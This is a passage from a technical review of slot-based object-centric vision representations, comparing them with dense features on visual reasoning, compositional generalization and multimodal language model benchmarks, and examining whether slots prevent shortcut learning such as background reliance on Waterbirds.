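*Aloe*, the model in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), used a transformer to combine question words with object vectors from MONet rather than slot attention. It answered questions about the videos of moving and colliding objects in CLEVRER, including why something happened and what would have happened under other circumstances. Object vectors greatly outperformed a grid of features from a standard convolutional network. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) still uses Aloe's transformer, giving it slots from 25 time steps of each video in a fixed order so that it can follow each object.

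A second line of work used matrix puzzles like those in human intelligence tests, in which one picture is missing from a three-by-three grid. For each candidate answer, the model in *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023) extracts slots from the eight given pictures and the candidate, labels each slot with its picture's row and column, and processes all the slots together with a transformer.

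Later models added a relational bottleneck, which gives the reader only the results of comparisons between objects, not the object vectors themselves. A rule such as "the two shapes match" can then transfer to shapes that never appeared in training. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* compares several readers after training on only 5 of 100 shapes and testing on the others. The four tasks are to judge whether two shapes match, to find a pair with the same relation as a given pair, to complete a set of three shapes, and to continue a pattern such as ABA. The table gives accuracy in percent:

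| Model | Slots | Same or different | Matching relation | Set of three | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| GAMR | no | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| GAMR on slots | yes | 63.0 | 59.6 | 32.8 | 61.9 |
| Transformer on slots | yes | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | yes | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Logic network on slots | yes | 98.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 |

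GAMR, which shifts its attention around the picture step by step, did worse on all four tasks when it used slots. The two best models, OCRA and the logic network, combine slots with a relational bottleneck, so slots alone don't explain their success.

High scores on such puzzles can also come from a shortcut. According to the same paper, a model that received only the candidate answers came close to the best accuracy of the time on one popular set of matrix puzzles. A useful control in visual question answering is therefore a reader that receives the question but no image.

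### Slots against dense features

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained 684 readers on 15 kinds of image representation. The most informative comparison is between DINOv2's dense features and DINOSAURv2, which groups the same features into slots, because both start from the same encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Questions about | Layers in reader | Dense features | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
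| CLEVR (plain solids) | 15 | 98.9 | 94.3 |
| CLEVRTex (textured solids) | 15 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| GQA (photographs) | 15 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| VQA-v2 (photographs) | 2 | 58.4 | 61.3 |

The VQA-v2 test included only questions whose answer was yes, no or a small number. Each dense result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

With a large reader, slots did not generally improve accuracy. But a two-layer reader did better with slots than with dense features on CLEVRTex, GQA and Multi-dSprites. From five layers on, dense features nearly matched slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that dense features contain the necessary information in a less explicit form, so the reader needs more processing to extract it.

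Most of the shortfall on CLEVR came from colour questions. On questions asking for an object's colour, the reader was right 63.0% of the time with slots and 99.7% with dense features. For shape, material and size, accuracy with slots was at least 96.8%. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that DINOSAURv2 was very sensitive to its training settings on this dataset. Training the slots to reconstruct features may also have contributed, because slots trained to reconstruct pixels gave 93.5% accuracy on the same colour questions.

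Slots trained to reconstruct pixels did poorly on textured scenes, as earlier segmentation results would suggest. On CLEVRTex, the original slot attention model reached only 55.3% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a single-vector summary. Across models, however, segmentation scores were a poor guide to accuracy. A much better guide was how well a small network could predict objects' properties from a representation.

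Single-vector summaries of a scene did badly even with a larger downstream model and more training. On Multi-dSprites, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a 20-layer model on these summaries, using eight times as many images and five times as many training steps. It still performed worse than a two-layer model trained on slots or dense features. Splitting the scene into several vectors clearly helps, but a plain grid of patches already splits it without slots.

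### Why dense features can catch up

Dense features may catch up because large encoders already indicate which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches, with vectors $x$ and $y$, belong to the same object. Their best probe computed

$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big),$$

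where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It was right for 90.2% of patch pairs with DINOv2-Large, while always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. The product in this formula has the same form as the match between a query and a key in attention, so a reader's attention layers could learn to group patches in much the same way.

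In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that this grouping signal weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart, until it reaches a floor. The signal is also weaker on large objects and less reliable for separating two objects of the same class. A downstream model that needs to connect the two ends of a bus may therefore have to do more of the grouping itself.

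But a strong signal of this kind doesn't seem necessary for good answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches, beat the trivial baseline by only 3.7 percentage points. Yet in Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' study, a 15-layer reader on MAE's dense features reached 99.0% on CLEVR and 91.1% on CLEVRTex. The comparison is loose because the probes used photographs rather than rendered scenes. Still, a large reader may be able to form groups that a simple probe cannot find.

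### New combinations of familiar properties

Greff and colleagues hoped that representing each object in a separate vector would help a model handle combinations it had never encountered, an ability called compositional generalization. For example, a model trained on red cubes and blue spheres should also be able to answer questions about blue cubes. Ordinary test sets rarely measure this, because they contain the same combinations as the training data.

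In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) built a controlled test of compositional generalization in three rendered worlds. CLEVRTex has 192 possible objects, defined by 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials. Super-CLEVR has vehicles that vary in shape, size, material, colour and texture, and MOVi-C has household objects in 36 shapes and 3 sizes. Each scene contained three to six objects. The researchers set aside 20% of the property combinations in each world for testing, but every individual property still appeared in training.

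They then made three training sets per world. In CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the easy set uses 80% of all combinations, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. Super-CLEVR has so many combinations that these shares left the test too easy, so the researchers used 10%, 5% and 1%. Each set has 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image, so the hard sets have less variety but the same number of images.

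The encoder was the smallest DINOv2 model, which yields 256 patch vectors per image. Its slot version, DINOSAURv2, reduces them to seven slots. For each input, Kapl and colleagues trained a small reader with two layers and a large one with five. They also trained an oracle, a reader that receives the true properties of every visible object instead of an encoded image. This is how the readers did on unseen combinations in CLEVRTex, in percent:

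| Reader's input | Small, easy | Small, medium | Small, hard | Large, easy | Large, medium | Large, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Dense features, 256 vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Dense features reduced to 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| 7 slots | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| Slots expanded to 256 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 |
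| True properties (oracle) | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small reader, slots raised accuracy by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 percentage points over the full dense features. With the large reader, which has three more layers, the changes were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1 points. Most of the advantage on CLEVRTex thus disappeared, and there was no measurable advantage left on the hard set.

CLEVRTex was also the most favourable of the three worlds. The table below lists the change in percentage points from dense features to slots:

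| World | Small, easy | Small, medium | Small, hard | Large, easy | Large, medium | Large, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Kapl and colleagues' conclusion that slots are superior in the harder settings holds for small readers, but with the large reader and the hard training sets, the largest gain is 0.4 points. With a second encoder, SigLIP2, slots again clearly helped the small reader but gave mixed results for the large one. On the hard version of Super-CLEVR, SigLIP2's dense features scored slightly higher than slots with the large reader, at 54.3% against 53.5%.

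Slots do look better when both inputs have the same size. Kapl and colleagues added an attention layer that condenses the 256 patch vectors into seven, and trained it together with the reader. On CLEVRTex, slots beat these seven vectors in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 17.1 points. But the slot module had already learned to reconstruct features on images from the same world, which gave it an advantage. The researchers also tried pretraining an attention layer in place of the slot module. This worked less well, though they say it may have needed more tuning.

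With the large reader and the easy training set, seven plain k-means cluster vectors gave only 52.7% accuracy, about 30 points less than seven slots. The learned parts of slot attention evidently matter here, even though Joy and colleagues found that removing them hardly changed the masks on PASCAL VOC. An object's mask can be good even if its vector lacks the details needed to answer a question.

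Seven slots may also have been too few. With 11 slots, the large reader reached 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% on CLEVRTex, matching or beating dense features on all three training sets. Making the reader deeper or wider did not consistently help with either slots or dense features.

### Perfect object descriptions are not enough

The oracle shows how much difficulty would remain if an encoder described every object perfectly. With the large reader, it scored at least 99.6% on combinations that had appeared in training, whichever CLEVRTex training set it used. On new combinations, its accuracy fell from 99.2% after easy training to 97.5% after medium and 76.2% after hard. The descriptions were perfect in all three cases, so the loss must come from what the reader learned.

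A likely cause is that the hard training set is full of accidental regularities. CLEVRTex has 24 combinations of shape and size. Each combination appears with an average of about 6.4 of the 8 materials in the easy set, but only about 1.6 in the hard set. A reader trained on the hard set can often infer an object's material from its shape and size, and may come to depend on doing so. Like a shortcut, this rule works for familiar objects but fails on new ones.

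Slots can't remove such regularities, because the regularities are in the properties of the objects. From the easy to the hard training set, the oracle lost 23.0 points on new combinations, slots lost 27.0, and dense features lost 30.0. Better object descriptions may reduce the loss somewhat, but more varied training data help with every kind of input.

Variety even mattered more than the number of images. In nearly every case, training on about 16,000 images from an easy set matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on all 40,000 from the medium set. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) similarly reports that image generators' accuracy on unseen combinations drops quickly as researchers remove more combinations from training, especially for spatial relations. Uselis and colleagues' models also improved sharply once their training data covered enough of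 the possible objects.

Representations without slots can also support new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that an encoder's vectors should be sums of parts, one for each property, that point in nearly perpendicular directions. CLIP and SigLIP encoders, which have no slots, come close to this structure, and those that come closer tend to do better on new combinations. This structure is similar to the disentanglement that Greff and colleagues wanted within each object vector, which slot attention doesn't guarantee.

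Kapl and colleagues also tested MOVi-C with backgrounds that had not appeared in training. Accuracy hardly changed for either input. With the large reader and easy training, it went from 60.0% to 60.1% for dense features and from 59.2% to 59.3% for slots. This suggests that new backgrounds alone did little harm. Because the benchmark did not link backgrounds to answers, the result is not evidence that slots prevent background shortcuts.

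### Savings in data and computation

The argument that slots save computation is stronger than the argument that they raise peak accuracy. One training step on DINOv2's dense features takes about four times as much computation as one on slots. The difference is far smaller than the ratio of 256 dense features to 7 slots, partly because the downstream model has to process the words of the question in both cases.

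On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, the large reader needed 1.5 times as much computation on dense features to match its best accuracy on slots. With three times as much, dense features were 3.5 points ahead. At small compute budgets, slots did better there than every alternative. These figures include only the reader's training. Training a slot module for a single small task adds the computation for the module itself, which in this study took 300,000 steps per dataset and difficulty level.

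Slots also reduced the number of images the reader needed. On the easy version of MOVi-C, Kapl and colleagues varied the training set from 1,024 images to the full 40,000. Slots generalized better than dense features at every size with the small reader, while with the large reader dense features matched them only at 40,000 images. Slots would therefore add little accuracy for a team with plenty of varied data and a large reader, but they might help other teams a good deal.

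### Slots as the eyes of a language model

Each reader so far was trained from scratch on one set of questions. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) evaluated slots with two large language models, Phi-2 and Qwen2-7B, which are much more capable readers. A small connector network converts each slot into a vector of the kind the language model normally receives for a piece of text. The researchers first trained only the connector, on 558,000 examples, and then the connector and language model together, on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. They could then test the result on many benchmarks without retraining it for each one.

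Singh and colleagues trained a "blind" control model whose image vectors were random noise. The table compares it with a model that uses seven DINOSAURv2 slots and one that uses 196 DINOv2 vectors. All three use Phi-2. The last column shows how much of DINOv2's gain over the blind model remains when slots replace the DINOv2 vectors. For GQA, this share is $(53.2-38.2)/(57.8-38.2)$, or 77%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Blind | Slots | DINOv2 | Share of gain kept |
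|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 64.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 99% |
| SugarCrepe | Choosing between similar captions | 49.4 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 81% |
| GQA | Objects, properties and relations | 38.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 77% |
| VQAv2 | Varied questions about photographs | 44.7 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 72% |
| OOD-CV | Unusual textures and backgrounds | 51.0 | 53.9 | 58.0 | 42% |
| NaturalBench | Image pairs that defeat guessing | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 37% |

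Seven slot vectors were almost enough to tell whether an object was present, but they did not match dense features on questions that need finer detail. The study compares seven slot vectors with 196 dense feature vectors, so some of the loss may come from using fewer vectors rather than from grouping features into objects.

Singh and colleagues describe most slot models as competitive with DINOv2 on OOD-CV, the benchmark that most directly tests whether slots make models robust. However, DINOSAURv2's slots kept less than half of the gain with Phi-2 and 77% with Qwen2-7B, so the result depends a good deal on the language model. The slots did not outperform DINOv2 with either language model.

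Slots also trailed on SugarCrepe, a test of compositional understanding. This does not necessarily contradict Kapl and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. SugarCrepe tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from one with an object or property changed, and the relevant combinations were not held out of the training data. The reader here is also very large and broadly trained, and dense features did relatively well under those conditions in the rendered worlds.

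The slots' training target also mattered. Singh and colleagues' own model, mFRESA, learns to reconstruct pixels, DINOv2 features and edge patterns together, and it raised GQA accuracy with Phi-2 to 53.9%. *Slot-MLLM* (2025) found that slots trained only to reconstruct images were inadequate for a multimodal language model and needed adapting to language. Better segmentation did not always lead to better answers. A refined version of DINOSAUR outlined objects in COCO much more accurately than DINOSAURv2 but scored about three points lower on VQAv2.

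### Which slot produced the answer

Slots let a person see which parts of the image belong to the vectors that most affected an answer. The Aloe paper did an early version of this by plotting how strongly the class token attended to each object. Dense features allow similar maps, but these spread over hundreds of patches and don't mark where one object ends.

Singh and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into a score, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA). For each question, they compute how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the output. They then select the $K$ most influential slots, where $K$ is the number of objects the question depends on, and compare their combined mask $A_n$ with the true mask $G_n$ of those objects:

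$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n]\cdot \frac{|A_n \cap G_n|}{|A_n \cup G_n|}$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a question asks for the colour of a horse, a correct answer that depends mainly on the slot for a fence still scores 0. An answer also scores lower if the horse is split across several slots, because only one of them counts.

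The test used 10,000 GQA questions with masks for the relevant objects. Across slot models and both language models, accuracy ranged from 60% to 71%, but AwGA was only 11% to 16%. DINOSAURv2 with Phi-2 had an accuracy of 66.3% and an AwGA of 11.9%, so on correctly answered questions the most influential slots overlapped with the relevant objects by only about 18% on average. A simpler score that ignores how much each slot influenced the answer gives an overlap of about 49%, so imprecise masks explain only part of the problem.

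The low scores don't prove that most correct answers were lucky guesses or shortcuts. Changing a slot slightly is an imperfect test of how much the model relies on it, and another standard attribution method gave even lower scores (7.9% for DINOSAURv2). A model may also have good reasons to use surrounding objects, such as to identify a partly hidden one. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a model used the right object just because its answer was correct and the image was neatly divided into slots. Inspecting a mask shows only which region was assigned to a slot, and the patch vectors in that region may already contain information about the rest of the scene.

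## The argument that slots prevent shortcuts

The argument for using slots to prevent shortcuts is that they represent parts of an image separately. If the bird and the lake have separate vectors, it should be easier for a classifier to rely on the bird. Whether it does depends on how it learns from the labels, which slot attention does not control.

### The claim and its premises

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues made the original, modest claim that object-centric representations have the "potential to improve sample efficiency and generalization". *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) went further and described the field's goal as giving networks something like human robustness. Arefin and colleagues then announced a "novel connection" between object-centric learning and spurious correlations, but their method also rebalances the training data,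 so it doesn't rely only on separating objects.

The boldest recent version of this argument comes from a robotics paper, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) propose a "structural bottleneck hypothesis" that dividing a scene into objects gives a model a built-in preference that "reduces reliance on spurious correlations". They argue that with dense features, the robot's controller receives mixed signals and has to learn the separation itself. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), another robotics paper, treats this mixing as an established finding.

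Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, are more explicit that the argument also requires a way to identify the foreground object. They hypothesize that isolating this object will "eliminate sources of spurious correlations", but their method uses a separate step to decide which object it is. They also point out that evidence for the usual claims about robustness and generalization is limited.

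Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each slot covers one object.
2. Each slot holds information about that object only.
3. The reader uses the slot of the relevant object.
4. Within that slot, the reader uses the relevant properties.

If all four conditions hold, neither the lake nor an irrelevant colour can affect the answer. Training slots to reconstruct an image can help them describe objects cleanly, with mixed success. This training does not constrain the reader, which learns from the labels and can use any slot it receives.

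### Perfect slots keep the background

Suppose the first two premises hold exactly, so that one slot describes only the bird, another describes only the lake, and the reader receives both. The lake still predicts the label in the training data, and training rewards the reader for using whatever predicts the label. Rearranging information without losing any of it does not change the probability of each class given that information, so the best possible predictor for the training data is the same as before.

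A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let waterbirds and landbirds be equally common. The bird's appearance indicates the right class in 90% of images, because some birds are small, blurred or partly hidden. The background indicates the right class in 95%. Within each class, the two cues err independently. Now take a waterbird on land whose appearance correctly suggests a waterbird. The odds in favour of the true class are

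$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{cues})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{cues})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95} = \frac{9}{19}.$$

The best reader for the training data therefore gives the true class a probability of $9/28 \approx 0.32$ and answers "landbird".

This reader follows the background whenever the cues conflict. It is 95% accurate on data like the training data, compared with 90% for a reader that uses only the bird. If the test set instead places half of each class on each background, the first reader's accuracy drops to 50%, while the bird-only reader stays at 90%. The first reader's worst-group accuracy is zero, even though its slots are flawless.

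A more reliable bird cue would help. If appearance indicated the correct class 99% of the time, the odds would be 99 to 19 in favor of the true class, giving it a probability of 0.84. But reliability varies from picture to picture. A reader that weights each cue by its reliability could use the bird in a sharp photograph and the background in a foggy one, and it would still often misclassify waterbirds on land in foggy photographs.

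### Would slots make the right rule easier to learn?

A reasonable reply is that real networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to learn, rather than finding the best predictor for their training data. If slots made the bird easier to use, training might favour it even though the lake remained available. Chapin and colleagues' hypothesis is best read as a claim about what a model tends to learn.

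Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) provide some support in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal for the training data, so they measured how far a network's reliance exceeded the optimal level. In synthetic data, networks relied more on a sufficiently available cue even when it was less predictive than the alternative. Linear models showed little of this bias, while deeper networks showed more. A reader that selects slots by their contents is nonlinear, so it could have the same bias.

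Size can make a feature more available. In images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, a ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the larger shape even when that colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Its accuracy on birds whose background did not match their type rose when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

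Slots might reduce this advantage. If a bird covers 30 of an image's 196 patches, the scenery accounts for 166 of the dense feature vectors, but it would account for only one of two slots if the slots separated the bird from the scenery perfectly. However, Hermann and colleagues did not test slots, and a model with seven slots may use several for scenery.

A network can ignore an object even when it fills half of the image. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Each of their images combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph of equal area. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other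 class had essentially no effect on their output. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

These networks mix information from both halves of the image, so the experiment doesn't show what a reader would do with two separate vectors. It does show that a network can ignore a useful cue that has its own region of the image. The bias isn't inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that use the photograph in this task.

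Shah and colleagues also found that networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complicated cues are more reliable. In one synthetic dataset, a single threshold on one cue gave the right class 95% of the time. Other cues predicted the class perfectly but required a more complicated rule, because the classes alternated across seven bands of each cue's values. Networks trained with all the cues used only the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. Networks trained without it learned the complicated cues and reached 100%. Telling water from land may likewise remain simpler than telling a gull from a crow, even when the background and the bird have separate slots.

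*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how one cue can block another. Once a network classifies most examples correctly with a cue it learned quickly, those examples contribute little to further learning. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. With the usual classification loss, each image's push on the network's output is proportional to the remaining error, which is one minus the probability assigned to the true class. Before training on two balanced classes, this error averages about 1/2. Let $\lambda$ be the share of images whose background contradicts the label. After the network has learned to trust the background exactly as much as the data justify, the average error is

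$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\lambda + \lambda\cdot(1-\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

For $\lambda = 0.05$ this is 0.095, so even a perfectly reliable bird cue would receive only about a fifth of the original push. The calculation is the same for slots and dense features. Slots would change the outcome only if they helped the reader learn the bird before the background.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a strong version of this effect for a small network. In its data, the correct label depends on whether two inputs match, while a third input offers a simple shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. When examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them approaches zero, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut.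 When such examples make up a fixed share of the data, the correct rule can catch up later in simulations, but the network also keeps the shortcut.

A preference for simple or prominent cues can also help a network learn the right feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks learned to classify digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. The simplicity bias of standard gradient descent helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the more prominent cue, but hurt when the pixel was brighter. Slots could make this bias an advantage if they made the bird more prominent than the lake.

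Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make it possible to say when this would matter. They model a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule has a fixed cost of $L$ bits, which reflects how hard it is to learn, plus $D$ extra bits per image for imperfect predictions. With $N$ images the total is $L + N D$. If the right rule is harder to learn but predicts better, it therefore wins once

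$$N > \frac{L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{right}}}.$$

Suppose the bird rule takes 1,100 bits to describe, the background rule takes 100, and the background rule needs 0.2 more bits per image. The bird rule then needs fewer bits in total above 5,000 images. If slots shortened its description to 600 bits and left the background rule unchanged, that threshold would fall to 2,500. In experiments on digits with misleading colours and watermarks, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted that networks would switch cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

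Slots could plausibly help in this way, which would fit Kapl and colleagues' finding that slots help most when readers are small or data are limited. But this requires the right rule to predict the training labels better than the shortcut. In the example with 90% and 95% cues it does not, and more data would favour a rule that combines both. Similarly, Marty and colleagues found that their networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, the networks shifted to watermarks that predicted the training labels better but would not be reliable elsewhere.

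Changing a classifier's training objective may prevent shortcuts more effectively than changing its input. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models to generate the images of each class, then assigned each new image to the class that explained it best. Such a model can't rely on the background alone, because it has to account for the whole image. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, against 32.2% for an ordinary classifier, with both trained from scratch. The architectures also differed, so the objective may not explain the entire gap. Slot models also learn to account for the whole image, but they do this when forming the slots, so an ordinary classifier trained on those slots can still rely on the background.

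### Background shortcuts and attribute shortcuts

A model that relies on a lake to classify a bird is using a background shortcut, because the misleading cue occupies different pixels from the bird. The cue can also be another object that usually appears nearby. An attribute shortcut relies on a property of the relevant object, such as its colour, so separating objects does not remove it.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training set, but the colours are shuffled or reversed in the test set. A simple convolutional network was 100% accurate in training and 23% accurate in the test, evidently because it had learned to identify digits by their colour.

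Stammer and colleagues then examined a zero that had the colour of the training set's nines and that the network had classified as a nine. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the decision highlighted the digit, but it could not reveal that the network was relying on the wrong property of the digit, its colour. The network could also score highly on the training images under a metric such as AwGA, which measures whether a correct answer depended on the right object.

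Perfect slots would put the digit's shape and colour in the same vector, since both describe the digit. The first three premises would then hold, but the classifier could still fail. A user can remove a background shortcut by discarding the lake's slot and keeping the bird's. Discarding the digit's slot would remove its shape along with its colour, so the classifier needs some way to ignore the colour within the slot.

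### Partial and total confounding

A further problem with the coloured digits is that colour and digit are totally confounded in training, so the colour always identifies the digit. The usual version of Waterbirds is only partly confounded, so a rule based on the bird can achieve a lower training error than one based on the scenery.

In the 100% version of Waterbirds, that difference disappears, because a perfect bird rule and a perfect background rule give identical answers on every training image. Their training errors are therefore equal:

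$$R_{\text{train}}(f_{\text{bird}}) = R_{\text{train}}(f_{\text{background}}) = 0.$$

On a test set with balanced backgrounds, the bird rule would still make no errors, while the background rule would be wrong half the time. More training images of the same kind would not favour either rule. Neither would cleaner slots, since the bird's slot and the lake's slot would each predict the label perfectly in training. Which rule the network learned would depend on the biases of the network and its training, and simplicity bias may well favour the background rule.

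Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, prove the general result for models that predict sound from video, where an event determines the sound but the appearance of the scene may give the event away. They also measured how the strength of confounding affects learning. Their simplest experiment had eight kinds of event and eight appearances, represented by vectors. The table gives the prediction error after they broke the link between event and appearance:

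| Strength of confounding in training | Direct model | Bottleneck model | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |
| 0.90 | 0.0021 | 0.0035 | 0.0021 |
| 0.95 | 0.0026 | 0.0049 | 0.0021 |
| 1.00 | 0.1816 | 0.1637 | 0.0020 |

The direct model's error grew slowly up to a confounding strength of 0.95, then jumped by a factor of 70. Partial confounding looks nearly harmless here because the event was easy to read from clean vectors, but on Waterbirds, ordinary classifiers already do badly on the worst group at 95% correlation.

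The bottleneck model, which compresses the video into a code before predicting the sound, failed in much the same way. So did a model that learned, without labels for the factors, to divide its code into a part for the sound and a part for everything else. Neither model uses slots, but their failures show that reorganizing a representation doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut when the shortcut and the right rule fit the training data equally well.

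Consistency training succeeded because it added information. Xu and colleagues changed the appearance of each example but kept the event the same, and penalized the model if its predicted sound changed. This requires knowing which property is irrelevant and being able to alter it. For a bird classifier trained on totally confounded data, the missing information could be a simple instruction that the label refers to the bird. Clean slots would make that instruction easier to follow, because the model could keep the bird's vector and discard the rest.

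## Whether each slot holds one object and nothing else

The argument that slots prevent shortcuts assumes that each slot covers one object and holds information about that object only. On photographs, current models meet the first assumption only roughly. The second is harder to check, because a slot's mask doesn't show what its vector contains. Most of the evidence so far suggests that the vector also contains information from elsewhere in the image.

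### Split objects, merged objects and spare slots

*Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida et al., 2026) lists the usual errors: splitting one object across several slots (over-segmentation), putting several objects into one slot (under-segmentation), and drawing an object's boundary in the wrong place. For a bird classifier, splitting the bird is the mildest error, since the slots that share it may still contain no background. A slot that covers the bird and a strip of lake is worse, because discarding the lake means discarding the bird too.

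Such errors are common on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' model, CODA, reached an instance mBO of 55.4 on PASCAL VOC and 36.6 on COCO, the highest COCO score among the models they compared. A slot that covered all 30 patches of a bird plus 25 patches of background would have an overlap of about 55%.

Most models use the same number of slots for every image in a dataset, so images with few objects have spare slots, which cause many of the split objects. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) started with 7 slots for PASCAL VOC, 8 for COCO, 12 for MOVi-C and 25 for MOVi-E. A MOVi-C scene with three objects and a background therefore has eight spare slots. Slot attention's update rule doesn't merge two slots that have settled on the same object. Training the model to reconstruct the image also does little to empty one of them, because two vectors can describe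 the object in more detail than one.

### Merging slots

Chatzisavvas and colleagues add a step that merges such slots. With $a_{ij}$ again standing for slot $j$'s share of patch $i$, the overlap between slots $j$ and $l$ is

$$O_{jl} = \frac{P_{jl}}{\sum_i a_{ij} + \sum_i a_{il} - P_{jl}}, \qquad P_{jl} = \sum_i a_{ij}\,a_{il}.$$

The method finds the pair of slots with the largest overlap. If that overlap exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the two slot vectors with their weighted average and adds their attention maps. The weights are proportional to each slot's total attention, so a slot with three times as much attention as the other contributes three quarters of the result. The method repeats this step until no pair's overlap exceeds the threshold, which comes from the distribution of overlaps during training.

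On PASCAL VOC, merging slots in an already trained DINOSAUR raised instance mBO from 44.0 to 46.0, and merging them during training as well raised it to 47.8. The gain doesn't come just from having fewer slots. Switching off surplus slots without combining their contents left class mBO at 51.2, the same as for the unmodified model, while merging raised it to 55.3.

Merging helps when slots compete for the same patches, but it can't repair a clean division of an object into parts. If one slot takes the dog's head and the other its body, with no patches in common, their overlap is zero and they stay separate. The largest possible overlap is 1/3, which occurs when both slots take exactly half of every patch, because any two slots' shares of a patch add up to at most one.

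Other methods adapt the number of slots to each image by selection. AdaSlot learns which slots to keep, MetaSlot removes slots that match the same learned prototype, and QASA, the method of Ouyang and colleagues, keeps those with the highest quality ratings. Chatzisavvas and colleagues collected published results for several of these methods, which the table gives as instance mBO:

| Method | Number of slots | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
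|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSlot | adaptive | 35.6 | 29.8 |
| QASA | adaptive | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| DINOSAUR with merging | adaptive | 48.4 | 39.6 |
| SPOT | fixed | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| SPOT with merging | adaptive | 49.5 | 41.4 |

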